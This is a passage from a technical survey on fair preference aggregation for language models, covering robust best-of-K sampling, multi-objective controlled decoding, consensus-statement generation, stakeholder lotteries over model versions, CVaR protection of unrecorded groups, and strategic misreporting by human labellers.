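In the earlier example, response A gives the majority a utility of 1 and the minority 0, C does the reverse, and B gives both groups 0.6. The rule selects B if it is among the samples. Otherwise every sample has a lowest score of 0, so they tie. If the reference model writes A 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%, the chance that B appears among K samples is 1 − 0.9^K, which is 34% for four samples and 81% for sixteen. If the model wrote B only 1% of the time, sixteen samples would include it 15% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance would take 299 samples.

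Best-of-K can nevertheless provide a minimum guarantee in percentiles of the reference model's responses. Suppose the developer promises each of n groups a response at or above its t-th percentile. As with the vetoes described earlier, a share of at least 1 − nt of the responses keeps every promise. The chance that K samples include one of these is at least

1 − (nt)^K

Sixteen samples are enough 97% of the time to find a response at or above the 40th percentile for each of two groups, or the 8th percentile for each of ten. Both percentiles are close to 1/n, the most that any single response can guarantee to n groups. When the groups agree, the result is much better, since the best of sixteen samples is at the 94th percentile on average.

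More sophisticated decoding still depends on the reference model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) studies methods that work only at decoding time and rely on learned preferences between pairs of responses. It proves that any such method can fall short in proportion to the error in those preferences times a measure of how poorly the reference model covers the possible responses.

#### A softer minimum

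Judging a response by its lowest score makes the choice depend heavily on one rater or one faulty reward model. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead combines several raters' ratings of each sampled response, using the score that Park and colleagues use to move between the mean and the minimum. Suppose three people rate one response 9, 9 and 3, and all rate another 6.5. The second response scores 6.50 at any α. The first scores 6.58 at α = −0.1, so it is chosen, but only 4.09 at α = −1, which gives the lowest rating more weight.

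In one version of the method, the developer picks the response on which raters disagree least from those scoring close to the best. Zou and colleagues tested this with human ratings, using some raters to choose the responses and others to evaluate them. Compared with choosing the response with the highest average rating from the same samples, the method raised the mean rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and the average on the worst tenth of prompts from 6.73 to 7.62. The gain was about 1.0 on the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement and 0.1 on the fifth with the least.

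The cautious rule also raised the mean. This can happen because a high average from only a few raters may be luck, and Zou and colleagues point out that the average is harder to estimate for a response that divides people. The worst tenth in this test refers to prompts, not users, so the result doesn't show whether any particular person was better served.

### Steering block by block

Best-of-K discards all but one of the complete responses. Son, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, intervene while the model is still writing. Their method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), needs a value estimate V_g(z) for each objective g, which is the expected reward of the finished response if the model adds the text z now and the reference model writes the rest.

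At each step, the method treats decoding as a game between a policy π, which chooses the next piece of text, and an adversary, which chooses weights w that add up to one:

max over π of min over w of λ · Σ w_g · V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

V_g(π) is the average of V_g(z) over the text the policy might add. The adversary puts its weight on the objective with the lowest value, so this is maximin with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. A larger λ allows more divergence.

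The order of the two players doesn't affect the result, because the objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights. We can therefore fix the weights and find the best policy for them, which has the same form as in ordinary preference training:

π(z) = π₀(z) · exp(λ · Σ w_g · V_g(z)) / Z(w)

Substituting this policy into the objective leaves only log Z(w). The adversary's weights are therefore the ones that minimize

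log E[exp(λ · Σ w_g · V_g(z))]

where E is the average over text drawn from the reference model. This is a convex problem with one unknown per objective, so simple numerical methods solve it quickly. At the solution, all objectives with a positive weight have the same expected value, and no other objective has a lower one.

In the example with A, B and C, treating each response as a single piece of text and setting λ = 5 gives these results:

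| Decoding | A | B | C | Majority's utility | Minority's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Equal weights | 66% | 15% | 19% | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Worst-case weights | 41% | 18% | 41% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Equal weights barely help the minority, because the reference model already favours A. The adversary's weights, 0.37 for the majority and 0.63 for the minority, double the minority's utility. If the majority makes up 80% of users, average utility falls from 0.66 to 0.52. At λ = 50 the policy gives B 95% of the time, and both groups get a utility of almost 0.6.

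#### The practical algorithm

A model can't evaluate every possible continuation, so Son and colleagues work with samples:

1. Sample K candidate blocks of B tokens each from the reference model.
2. Estimate every objective's value for every candidate with a small trained network.
3. Find the adversary's weights for these K candidates by repeated small updates.
4. Add the candidate with the highest weighted value to the text, and repeat until the response is complete.

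Step 4 takes the top candidate as a shortcut, instead of drawing the next block at random from the closed-form policy as the theory requires. This can upset the balance between the groups. Suppose the sixteen candidates in the example are eleven copies of A, two of B and three of C, with λ = 5. The weights are again 0.37 and 0.63, so the weighted values are 0.37 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.63 for C. The algorithm picks C, which gives the majority nothing, while robust best-of-K would have picked B from the same candidates. The risk is smaller when a response consists of many blocks, because a block that suits the minority lowers the majority's expected value, and the next set of weights can then shift towards the majority. Son and colleagues examined a response in which the weights moved back and forth between safety and instruction-following in this way.

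#### Results and cost

Son and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, on three datasets. On the Helpful-Harmless dataset, which has two objectives, the reward for the worse-served one depended on the number of candidates and the length of the blocks:

| Candidates | Whole responses, equal weights | Whole responses, worst-case weights | 16-token blocks, equal weights | 16-token blocks, worst-case weights |
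|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.27 |

Worst-case weights always helped, but choosing in short blocks helped more. With sixteen candidates, using worst-case weights added 0.10 to 0.15, while choosing every 16 tokens instead of once per response added more than 0.4. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the average of the two rewards reached 0.78.

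The effect on average reward depended on how far the objectives conflicted. When one prompt asked the model about the ugliest part of its body, equal weights produced an evasive answer that scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD produced one that scored 1.41 and 1.15, so the average rose too. On UltraFeedback, with five objectives, equal weights improved four of them but lowered safety, while RMOD raised safety with a small loss elsewhere. When the researchers left safety out, RMOD did better than equal weights on all four remaining objectives. Since equal weights are meant to maximize the average of the four, this probably reflects errors in the value estimates or the shortcut in step 4.

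The third dataset, ValuePrism, scores comments on everyday situations by how well they support values such as autonomy, justice and compassion. RMOD did better than equal weights for every number of values up to ten, but the lowest reward fell for both methods as values were added. Adding the values in the opposite order gave a lower reward when there were only two, so part of the decline came from particular values that were hard to satisfy.

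Finding the worst-case weights adds little time. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the same block-by-block method without the adversary. But best-of-16 took 1.0 second and a single ordinary response took 0.32, so steering made the model about ten times slower. Son and colleagues avoided this slowdown by training the model to imitate RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts. The trained model was as fast as the original and reached a worst-case reward of 1.00, but this approach requires the retraining that RMOD avoids.

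All these rewards come from the reward models that guided the decoding. As an independent check, the researchers had GPT-4o score each response for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if its lower score beat the lower score of the reference model's response. The win rates were:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| Best of 16, helpfulness reward only | 58.5% |
| Imitation of RMOD | 57.9% |
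| Equal weights, 16-token blocks | 57.6% |
| Best of 16, lowest reward | 52.6% |

With 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the first four are hard to tell apart. Robust best-of-K was the weakest, and its win rate fell from 54.2% to 52.6% when the number of samples rose from eight to sixteen. Son and colleagues attribute this drop to overoptimization of the harmlessness reward model. A minimum is especially sensitive to errors in the reward scores, because a single inaccurate score can decide which response is selected.

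#### Qualities and people

The objectives in these experiments are qualities of a response, not groups of users, but the two are linked if each user's utility is a weighted average of the quality scores, with weights that differ between users. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, so the lowest quality score is a minimum guarantee for every user, and the developer doesn't need to know anyone's weights or group. This works only if users agree on what makes an answer helpful or safe and differ only in how much they care about each. The guarantee is also overcautious if nobody cares about just one quality.

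If each objective is instead a group's satisfaction, the algorithm stays the same but the problem is harder. A balanced answer may please a reader who wants both helpfulness and safety, but it may please neither of two groups that want opposite answers. The scores also need a common scale. For UltraFeedback, Son and colleagues gave each reward the same mean and spread across the reference model's responses. Doing this for groups would assume that the reference model already satisfies them all equally, which would hide one group's lower satisfaction if the model writes badly in its language. Each group's value estimates would also need enough of that group's feedback to predict its reaction from a half-written answer.

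### Writing a consensus statement token by token

People sometimes want one text that represents all of them, such as a joint statement on a political question. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) builds fairness into the choice of each token, whereas the Habermas machine uses voting on complete drafts.

Each participant, or agent, writes an opinion in their own words. The researchers put this opinion in a language model's prompt and ask it to write from that point of view. The probability π_i that this prompted model gives to the next token stands for how much agent i likes it. An agent's utility for a complete statement is the sum of the logarithms,

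U_i = Σ log π_i(token | text so far)

and the aim is to find the statement whose lowest utility is highest. Nobody has to train a reward model for each person.

There are too many possible statements to search exhaustively, and always choosing the token with the highest minimum probability across agents can lead to a statement with a lower minimum. Suppose one opening word has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 for two agents, and another has 0.3 for both. The second word has the higher minimum, but if the first can be followed by a word at 0.6 and 0.9, its joint probabilities become 0.30 and 0.18, while the best continuation of the second, at 0.4 for both, gives only 0.12 for each. Blair and Larson's lookahead search examines all continuations a few tokens ahead and then commits to the first token of the best one. Their beam search keeps several partial statements at once, extends each of them,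 and retains those with the highest minimum. A reference model proposes the candidate tokens, so the search can't reach a statement that is unlikely under that model. A final prompt polishes the wording.

#### A stable lottery over statements

The groups could also accept a lottery over statements. For this case, Blair and Larson use each statement's full probability under an agent's model as that agent's utility, and find the lottery p that maximizes Nash welfare. The result lies in the ex-ante core. This means there is no coalition S of the n agents and no other lottery p′ for which every member has

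(|S| / n) · U_i(p′) ≥ U_i(p)

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. In other words, a coalition that controlled only its proportional share of the probability couldn't make any member better off without making another worse off. For a coalition of one, this is the proportional guarantee of Nash welfare described earlier. The proportional veto core, by contrast, protects coalitions against responses they dislike.

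The lottery covers complete statements, but a model writes one token at a time. The developer therefore adds up the probability of all statements that begin with the text so far, and gives each possible next token the fraction of that total belonging to statements that continue with it. Blair and Larson prove that this reproduces the lottery exactly. In a test with three tokens per step and four steps, coalitions could improve on a uniform lottery and on always choosing the highest total utility, but not on this lottery.

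That test had only 81 statements. With two options per step and 50 steps, there would be about 10¹⁵. Grouping tokens into chunks reduces this number, and the core property holds among the statements that remain. But the chunks may leave out a statement that everyone values highly, and Blair and Larson prove that the resulting loss of Nash welfare has no upper limit.

The utilities are also questionable, because small differences in token probability compound over a whole text. Suppose two agents each have a favourite 50-token statement with an average token probability of 1/3, and a compromise of the same length averages 1/3.1 for both. The compromise is only 19% as probable as each favourite. If each agent's model gives the other's favourite almost no probability, a coin flip between the favourites yields 50% of the maximum for each agent and so has higher Nash welfare. The stable lottery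 would choose randomly between two partisan statements and never select the compromise, even though it is nearly as good per token for both agents.

#### Egalitarian perplexity

To compare methods for writing a single statement, Blair and Larson use perplexity, the inverse of the average token probability on a logarithmic scale. A perplexity of 4 means that the agent's model finds the text as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. Egalitarian perplexity is the figure for the agent with the highest perplexity, so lower is better. On three issues from the Habermas machine's data, one of which was whether we live in a golden age of democracy, the averages were:

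| Method | Egalitarian perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Lookahead search | 4.18 |
| Best of 4 samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas machine's procedure, same language model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas machine statement | 15.69 |

These figures are biased toward the search methods. Beam search minimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures, and Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the statements and scored them. Another model wrote the original Habermas statements, so differences in style alone could raise their perplexity. In a further experiment, Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements, Gemma and Llama each scored them, and GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods on behalf of each agent. The last column gives the worst rank each method received from any agent, averaged over the tests.

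| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas procedure | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Lookahead search | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Beam search beat the best of five samples by Gemma's measure but did clearly worse by Llama's. Sampling 50 statements and keeping the one with the best minimum came first in all three columns. The Habermas procedure had more than twice the perplexity of lookahead search by Gemma's measure, but a slightly better worst rank.

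Perplexity is also a weak guide to what people think. Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who wrote opinions about abortion and rated five statements. The model's probabilities correlated only weakly with the ratings, even when the model saw the whole opinion, though the correlation rose with the length of the opinion. A phrase can be easy to predict without expressing anything the person believes. In a test with the views of 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, beam search produced a statement with a perplexity of 3.29. It calls for better housing, transport, roads and mental-health services and a welcoming community. Hardly anyone would object to that statement, but it resolves few disagreements.

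### Mixing finished versions of a model

A developer who can't observe a group's preferences directly can ask its representatives whether they accept a proposed arrangement. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, imagine a chatbot with two finished versions. The strict version gives a harmful reply to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version gives a harmful reply to 1% of risky prompts and refuses 2% of harmless requests. The developer can send each conversation to one of the versions at random, which makes each overall rate an average of the two versions' rates, weighted by each version's probability of being chosen.

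A safety team accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital accepts at most 9% refusals. Neither version of the model meets both limits, but a mixture of the two does if the strict version handles between 62.5% and 70% of conversations. If it handles two thirds, the mixture produces about 0.47% harmful replies and 8.7% refusals.

In general, stakeholder i has a score u_i(j) for each version j and a threshold τ_i, and accepts a lottery that uses version j with probability x_j if

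Σ x_j · u_i(j) ≥ τ_i

This is the minimum threshold from the earlier comparison of objectives, except that each stakeholder sets the level. The guarantee applies to averages, so a person whose conversation goes to the lenient version still faces that version's risk of a harmful reply.

#### What yes-or-no answers reveal

The developer may not know the scores or the thresholds. For example, a hospital may keep its test data private, and a regulator's standard may exist only as legal text. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) shows that asking "Would you accept this mixture?" is enough.

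The developer first asks the stakeholder about each version alone. Between an accepted and a rejected version, the answer changes exactly once as the proportions change, so the developer can find the turning point by repeated halving. The hospital accepts 50% strict, rejects 75%, then accepts 62.5% and 68.75%, so after four questions its limit is known to be between 68.75% and 75%. With m versions, m − 1 such searches are usually enough to determine everything the stakeholder would accept. The number of questions per stakeholder grows in proportion to m · log(1/ε), where ε is the precision of the scores.

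The answers don't reveal the starting point or the units of a stakeholder's scores. The developer needs neither here, because satisfying all the stakeholders never requires comparing one stakeholder's utility with another's.

Choo and colleagues also avoid learning everyone's limits. Their algorithm proposes a mixture, which each stakeholder accepts or rejects. When a stakeholder rejects it, the algorithm learns that stakeholder's limits in full and proposes a new mixture that respects all the limits found so far. It ends with a mixture that everyone accepts or with proof that none exists. If none exists, they recommend changing the menu, for example by adding a safer version.

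#### When no mixture satisfies everyone

Suppose a regulator also limits harmful replies to 0.3%. The strict version must then handle at least 87.5% of conversations, but the hospital accepts at most 70%, so no split satisfies both. The developer still has to deploy something, and keeping the present system is also a choice that somebody may reject.

Teh and Goldberg look for the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject. In the example, any share between 62.5% and 70% fails only the regulator, and any share of 87.5% or more fails only the hospital. Counting rejections can't rank these two options, and it rules out the compromises in between, which both stakeholders would reject. It also favours the majority. If 80 customers have one requirement and 20 have an incompatible one, the rule always fails the 20, no matter how badly. A developer who wants to protect groups would have to count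 each group as one stakeholder.

Finding the mixture with the fewest rejections is easy with a few versions. With many versions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case unless P = NP, even if the developer knows all the requirements.

The developer may also be unable to ask everybody. A random sample is enough to keep the number of extra rejections below a chosen share of the population, and the required sample doesn't grow with the population. The proven bound is loose, requiring about 285,000 people for three versions, a margin of 10% of the population and 95% confidence. In simulations with 500 stakeholders, a sample of 120 led to fewer than ten extra rejections on average. Always consulting the same people is much riskier. Teh and Goldberg prove that a fixed procedure that asks only K of n stakeholders about three or more versions can end with a mixture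 that all the others reject, even though some version would have satisfied everyone. This can happen when the people it asks would accept either of two versions but everyone else would accept only one of them.

Counting rejections ignores how badly a mixture misses each requirement. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, therefore measure how far the mixture is from the nearest point on each stakeholder's boundary, after putting the boundaries in a standard form. They minimize

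((1/n) · Σ v_i^p)^(1/p)

where v_i is stakeholder i's distance, or zero if i accepts. At p = 1 this is the average, and as p grows it approaches the largest distance. In the chatbot example, minimizing the largest distance sends 78.75% of conversations to the strict version. Harmful replies are then 0.37% against the regulator's limit of 0.3%, and refusals are 9.9% against the hospital's 9%. Both reject the mixture, but neither requirement fails by as much as it might have. In a simulation with three clusters of stakeholders, moving from p = 1 to the largest distance cut the worst violation from 0.391 to 0.225 and raised the average from 0.047 to 0.066.

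The distance measures how much the mixture would have to change, not how much anyone suffers, so treating equal distances as equally serious is a convention. The distance can't be determined for a stakeholder who rejects at least two versions and only just accepts the rest, because their answers show which mixtures are acceptable but not how quickly the others get worse. As Teh and Goldberg stress, requirements that must hold without exception shouldn't enter the average. They should instead limit which mixtures the developer considers. If the regulator's limit is law, the strict version must get at least 87.5% of conversations, and the hospital has to accept a 10.75% refusal rate or wait for a better version.

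## Users with no recorded group, and groups that misreport

A guarantee for groups covers only the groups that the developer has recorded, so it may miss the worst-served people if they do not form one of those groups. It also depends on what members report about their preferences, so a group that understands the rule can gain by exaggerating its preferences.

### People whom the recorded groups miss

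Suppose a developer records users' age and language, and each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of users. The model gives them these average utilities:

| | English | Spanish | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 45 or over | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| All ages | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each recorded group averages 0.6, so the model looks equal, but half the users get only 0.2. The developer could also list the four combinations as groups, but with more traits there are soon too many to list. Even the method of Brodkey and colleagues, which handles overlapping groups, needs a list fixed in advance, and that list can't include a trait that nobody recorded.

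The result also depends on how finely the developer divides people. Suppose a minority has two halves with different tastes:

| Utility | Majority | Minority, one half | Minority, other half | Minority average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response E | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Response F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Maximin always gives E if the developer treats the minority as one group, and always gives F if the developer splits it into two halves. F raises one half of the minority from 0.3 to 0.5 and makes everyone else worse off.

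Under some rules, splitting a group of people with identical tastes into several groups can change the result. Nash welfare with equal weights counts a majority four times if the developer records it as four groups, which moves the result towards the majority's favourite. Equal vetoes are also sensitive to splitting, since going from two groups to five lowers the percentile that each group can count on from about the 50th to the 20th. Splitting doesn't affect maximin, because the lowest utility doesn't depend on how many groups share it.

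### Protecting the worst-served fraction

A developer can avoid lists altogether by protecting whichever users do worst. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average utility of the worst-served fraction α of users. With u_i(π) for the average utility that policy π gives user i, it equals

CVaR_α(π) = max over t of { t − (1/α) · E[max(t − u_i(π), 0)] }

where E is the average over users. The best t is a utility that separates the worst-served fraction from the rest. Suppose two of ten users get 0.1 and 0.3, and the others get at least 0.5. For α = 0.2 we can take t = 0.5. The shortfalls below t are 0.4 and 0.2, their average over all ten users is 0.06, and the formula gives 0.5 − 5 × 0.06 = 0.2, the average for the two.

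Every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of users has an average utility of at least CVaR_α. To see why, take a subgroup with share s and any value of t. The subgroup's total shortfall below t is at most the whole population's, so its average shortfall is at most 1/s times the population's. Its average utility is therefore at least

t − (1/s) · E[max(t − u_i(π), 0)]

and since s is at least α, replacing 1/s with 1/α can only lower this number. The best choice of t then gives CVaR_α. The argument covers all large enough subgroups at once, including combinations of traits that nobody recorded. In the example with age and language, CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0.2, which exposes the problem that the recorded groups hide.

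At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the lowest utility of any user. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to a majority of 80% and 0, 0.6 and 1 to a minority of 20%. Maximizing CVaR gives A every time if α is above one half and B every time if α is below one half. The developer can therefore protect the minority without knowing who belongs to it. But CVaR guarantees nothing for subgroups smaller than α, and maximizing it still requires an estimate of each user's utility on a common scale.

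#### Origins in machine learning

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues introduced the idea of protecting unrecorded groups to machine learning in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They wanted to prevent a feedback loop in which badly served users leave and stop supplying data, which makes the next model worse for people like them. In one simulation, the model started with similar accuracy for two groups of equal size. Chance differences grew under ordinary retraining until, after 500 rounds, one group had almost vanished from the data.

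Their remedy is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Maximizing CVaR is equivalent to facing an adversary who can multiply any user's weight by up to 1/α. The adversary in Hashimoto and colleagues' method can choose any distribution Q whose chi-squared divergence from the training distribution P, the average of (Q/P − 1)² over P, is at most r. If every group makes up at least a share α_min of the users, they set

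r = (1/α_min − 1)²

and show that the adversary's loss is then an upper bound on every minority's loss. For groups of at least 20%, this radius is 16. A radius of 1/α_min − 1, which is 4, would be enough, because no group's data can be more than five times as dense as the population's. The larger radius makes training more pessimistic than it needs to be. The method prevented the feedback loop in their examples, and it raised minority users' satisfaction in an autocomplete test with online workers.

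#### Chasing mistakes

A rule that looks for the worst cases also finds errors. Suppose everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, but one recorded choice in ten is a mistake. A developer trains a reward model to minimize the average loss on the worst-predicted fraction α of comparisons:

| Fraction α | Predicted chance that y₁ wins |
|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary training) | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |

At 20%, mistakes make up half of the worst-predicted comparisons, and the model learns no preference even though everyone agrees. The developer can reduce the problem by averaging each user's loss over many comparisons before selecting the worst-served users, since honest mistakes then affect everyone about equally. But a user who always answers at random would still be among the worst-served, and the remedy for noisy groups, subtracting the best achievable loss, is hard to apply to one person with a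 few answers.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Developers can average over a user's answers only if they know which answers came from the same person. Often they have just one comparison from each of many unidentified people. If one response wins 74% of comparisons, everyone may pick it 74% of the time, or 80% of people may pick it nine times in ten and the other 20% one time in ten. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about the annotators, no method can learn how responses rank by average utility, even with only two responses and two types of user. Standard estimators also cannot recover how much users' utilities vary.

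For a minimum guarantee, the missing information can be decisive. Each population below consists of two equally large types with exactly opposite tastes:

| Utility | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, one half | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Population 1, other half | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Population 2, one half | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Population 2, other half | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In both populations every comparison splits evenly, because the two halves have exactly opposite preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use such opposite pairs to prove that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the mix of preferences. In population 1, Y is the compromise and nobody's worst response. In population 2, X is the compromise and Y is the worst response for half the users. The developer cannot learn whether to choose X or Y from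 more data of the same kind. Giving all three responses equally often yields an average of 0 for every user in either population, but each user gets their worst response a third of the time.

An even split between two options can also come from people who have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates lasting differences between people from answers people can't give when they must choose one of two options, and examines when comparison data can distinguish them.

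### Learning about hidden types

#### Two answers from the same person

Knowing that two answers came from the same person helps distinguish a divided population from a uniform one. In the 74% example, if every user picks y₁ with probability 0.74, a person asked twice picks it both times with probability 0.74² ≈ 55%. If 80% of users pick y₁ with probability 0.9 and the other 20% with probability 0.1, that probability rises to 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 65%. The difference, about 0.10, is the variance of the users' choice probabilities in the divided population.

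Shirali and colleagues estimate this variance by training a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, so nobody has to answer a question twice. They use it to correct the DPO loss. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average utility. The correction improves the mean, not the minimum, but developers can also use the variance to detect disagreement that an average conceals.

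With much richer data, in which someone of every type judges each pair, training only on the pairs where all types agree leads to the policy with the highest average utility, given enough data. In a test with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and three simulated types of user who wanted responses of different lengths, this method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. For the policy trained directly on the comparisons, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

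However, the method wastes a lot of data. If one type picks y₁ nine times in ten and another picks it one time in ten, they agree on only 18% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no direct loss of this kind can use the pairs on which types disagree and still find the best policy. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids the waste, and maximin needs those models anyway.

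#### Choosing among three responses

A developer who can ask each person only one question can offer three responses instead of two. Suppose people choose among X, Y and Z with probabilities proportional to e raised to each response's utility, which extends the Bradley–Terry model. People in population 1 then pick Y 24% of the time and people in population 2 pick it 38%, so the developer can use the data to distinguish the two populations.

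Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices generally identify the whole distribution of preferences, given unlimited users. The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that these features vary enough, and that the responses people see don't depend on their type. It also depends on the exact form of the choice model. Even when these assumptions hold, one answer per person shows how common each type is but not which type a particular user belongs to.

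To find the types in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues use a form of expectation-maximization that gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each type and trains one policy π_k per type. They then train a common policy π to minimize the largest regret of any type, which they compute as

R_k(π) = β · E over π_k of [log(π_k(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] − β · E over π of [log(π_k(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

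As in DPO, the method computes utilities from the policies, so it needs no reward models. After each round of training, a type's weight grows exponentially with its regret, and annotators who probably belong to that type count for more in the next round.

The researchers tested the method on survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and on phrases that simulated users with different personalities found more or less fitting. The table shows the largest regret of any inferred type:

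| Method | Surveys | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Random choice among the types' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Minimax regret had the lowest regret figure in both tests, but the figures are for inferred types and are measured against policies that the method itself had learned for them. The personality test reports four inferred types, although the researchers simulated only three personalities, so a low figure doesn't prove that every real group did well.

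Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each simulated user answered only once. Offering three phrases instead of two raised the best policy's accuracy for the two opposite personalities from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. With known types and plenty of data, accuracy was between 71% and 77.3%, so three-way choices recovered only part of the missing information.

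### Gaining by misreporting

Even perfect records don't help if people answer strategically. With the responses A, B and C, maximin gives B every time and both groups get 0.6. Suppose the minority understates how much it likes the compromise:

| Minority's reported utility for B | Policy | Minority's true utility | Majority's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | Always B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | B 91%, C 9% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
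| Just above 0.4 | B 83%, C 17% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | A 50%, C 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The minority appears worse off than it is, so maximin compensates it with some of its favourite response. If the minority exaggerates too much, B no longer looks like a good compromise, and the model alternates between A and C. The majority can exaggerate in the same way. If both groups report 0.45 for B, the model again alternates between A and C, and both groups end up with 0.5.

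If members of the minority falsely reported a utility of 0.5 for B, the lie would be hard to detect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest members choose B over A 65% of the time and C over B 60% of the time. Members reporting 0.5 would make each of these choices 62% of the time, which changes only about one answer in forty.

A person can also gain by lying about something they don't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for MaxMin-RLHF with two responses and two labellers, whose judgments supply the training data. The balanced response scores 0.5 on each of two qualities, and the unbalanced response scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One labeller, Ann, cares only about the first quality, while the other, Ben, gives each quality a weight of one half. The balanced response is worth 0.5 to both.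 The unbalanced one is worth 0.75 to Ann and 0.375 to Ben, so maximin selects the balanced one. If Ann pretends to dislike the second quality as much as she likes the first, the balanced response appears worthless to her. A model that has to give one response then selects the unbalanced one, and Ann gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

A single labeller can do far more damage when a method maximizes the sum of reported utilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case in which all labellers but one mildly like the same response. The other falsely reports the strongest possible preference for a feature that nobody cares about, which outweighs everyone else's reports. As a result, the group loses almost all of its welfare, while the labeller who lied gains almost nothing.

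### Limiting manipulation

#### The cost of removing every incentive to lie

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, the welfare of any strategyproof method can be as low as 1/k of the best possible. They rely on a classic result about voting, which is that a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed person's wishes, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds.

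Suppose ten people each have a different favourite response, which they value at 1. They all value one further response at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. Following the wishes of a randomly chosen person gives everyone about 0.1 on average, because it never selects the response that all ten value at 0.99. The worst-off person loses as much as the average person.

To avoid this, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and restrict the problem. Their method estimates how much each labeller values each feature of a response, takes the median across labellers for each feature, and trains on a cautious estimate of the result. The guarantee requires that the policy can set every feature independently, so that only the sign of each median matters. If you like a feature and the median labeller dislikes it, claiming to like it more doesn't move the median. If the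 median labeller agrees with you, you already have what you want. Any remaining gain from lying comes from estimation errors and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller.

The median protects against exaggeration but does little for a minority, because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 80% of labellers value a feature at 1 and 20% value it at −9. The median is 1, so the model includes the feature, although the average is −1. The researchers' bound on lost welfare assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows, which doesn't happen in this example. Maximin protects the minority by responding to how badly off it reports being, but this also gives groups a reason to exaggerate.

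#### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, limit manipulation without trying to eliminate it, and they need no group labels. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite response and aim to give each favourite a probability close to its group's share of the population. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal these shares, but they do limit them. Let u_i be the lowest win rate of response y_i against any other response. People whose favourite is y_i choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed u_i. The policy is

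π(y_i) = u_i / Σ u_j

summed over all responses. Kim and colleagues prove that it satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** A response's probability cannot fall because someone ranks it higher.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it too.
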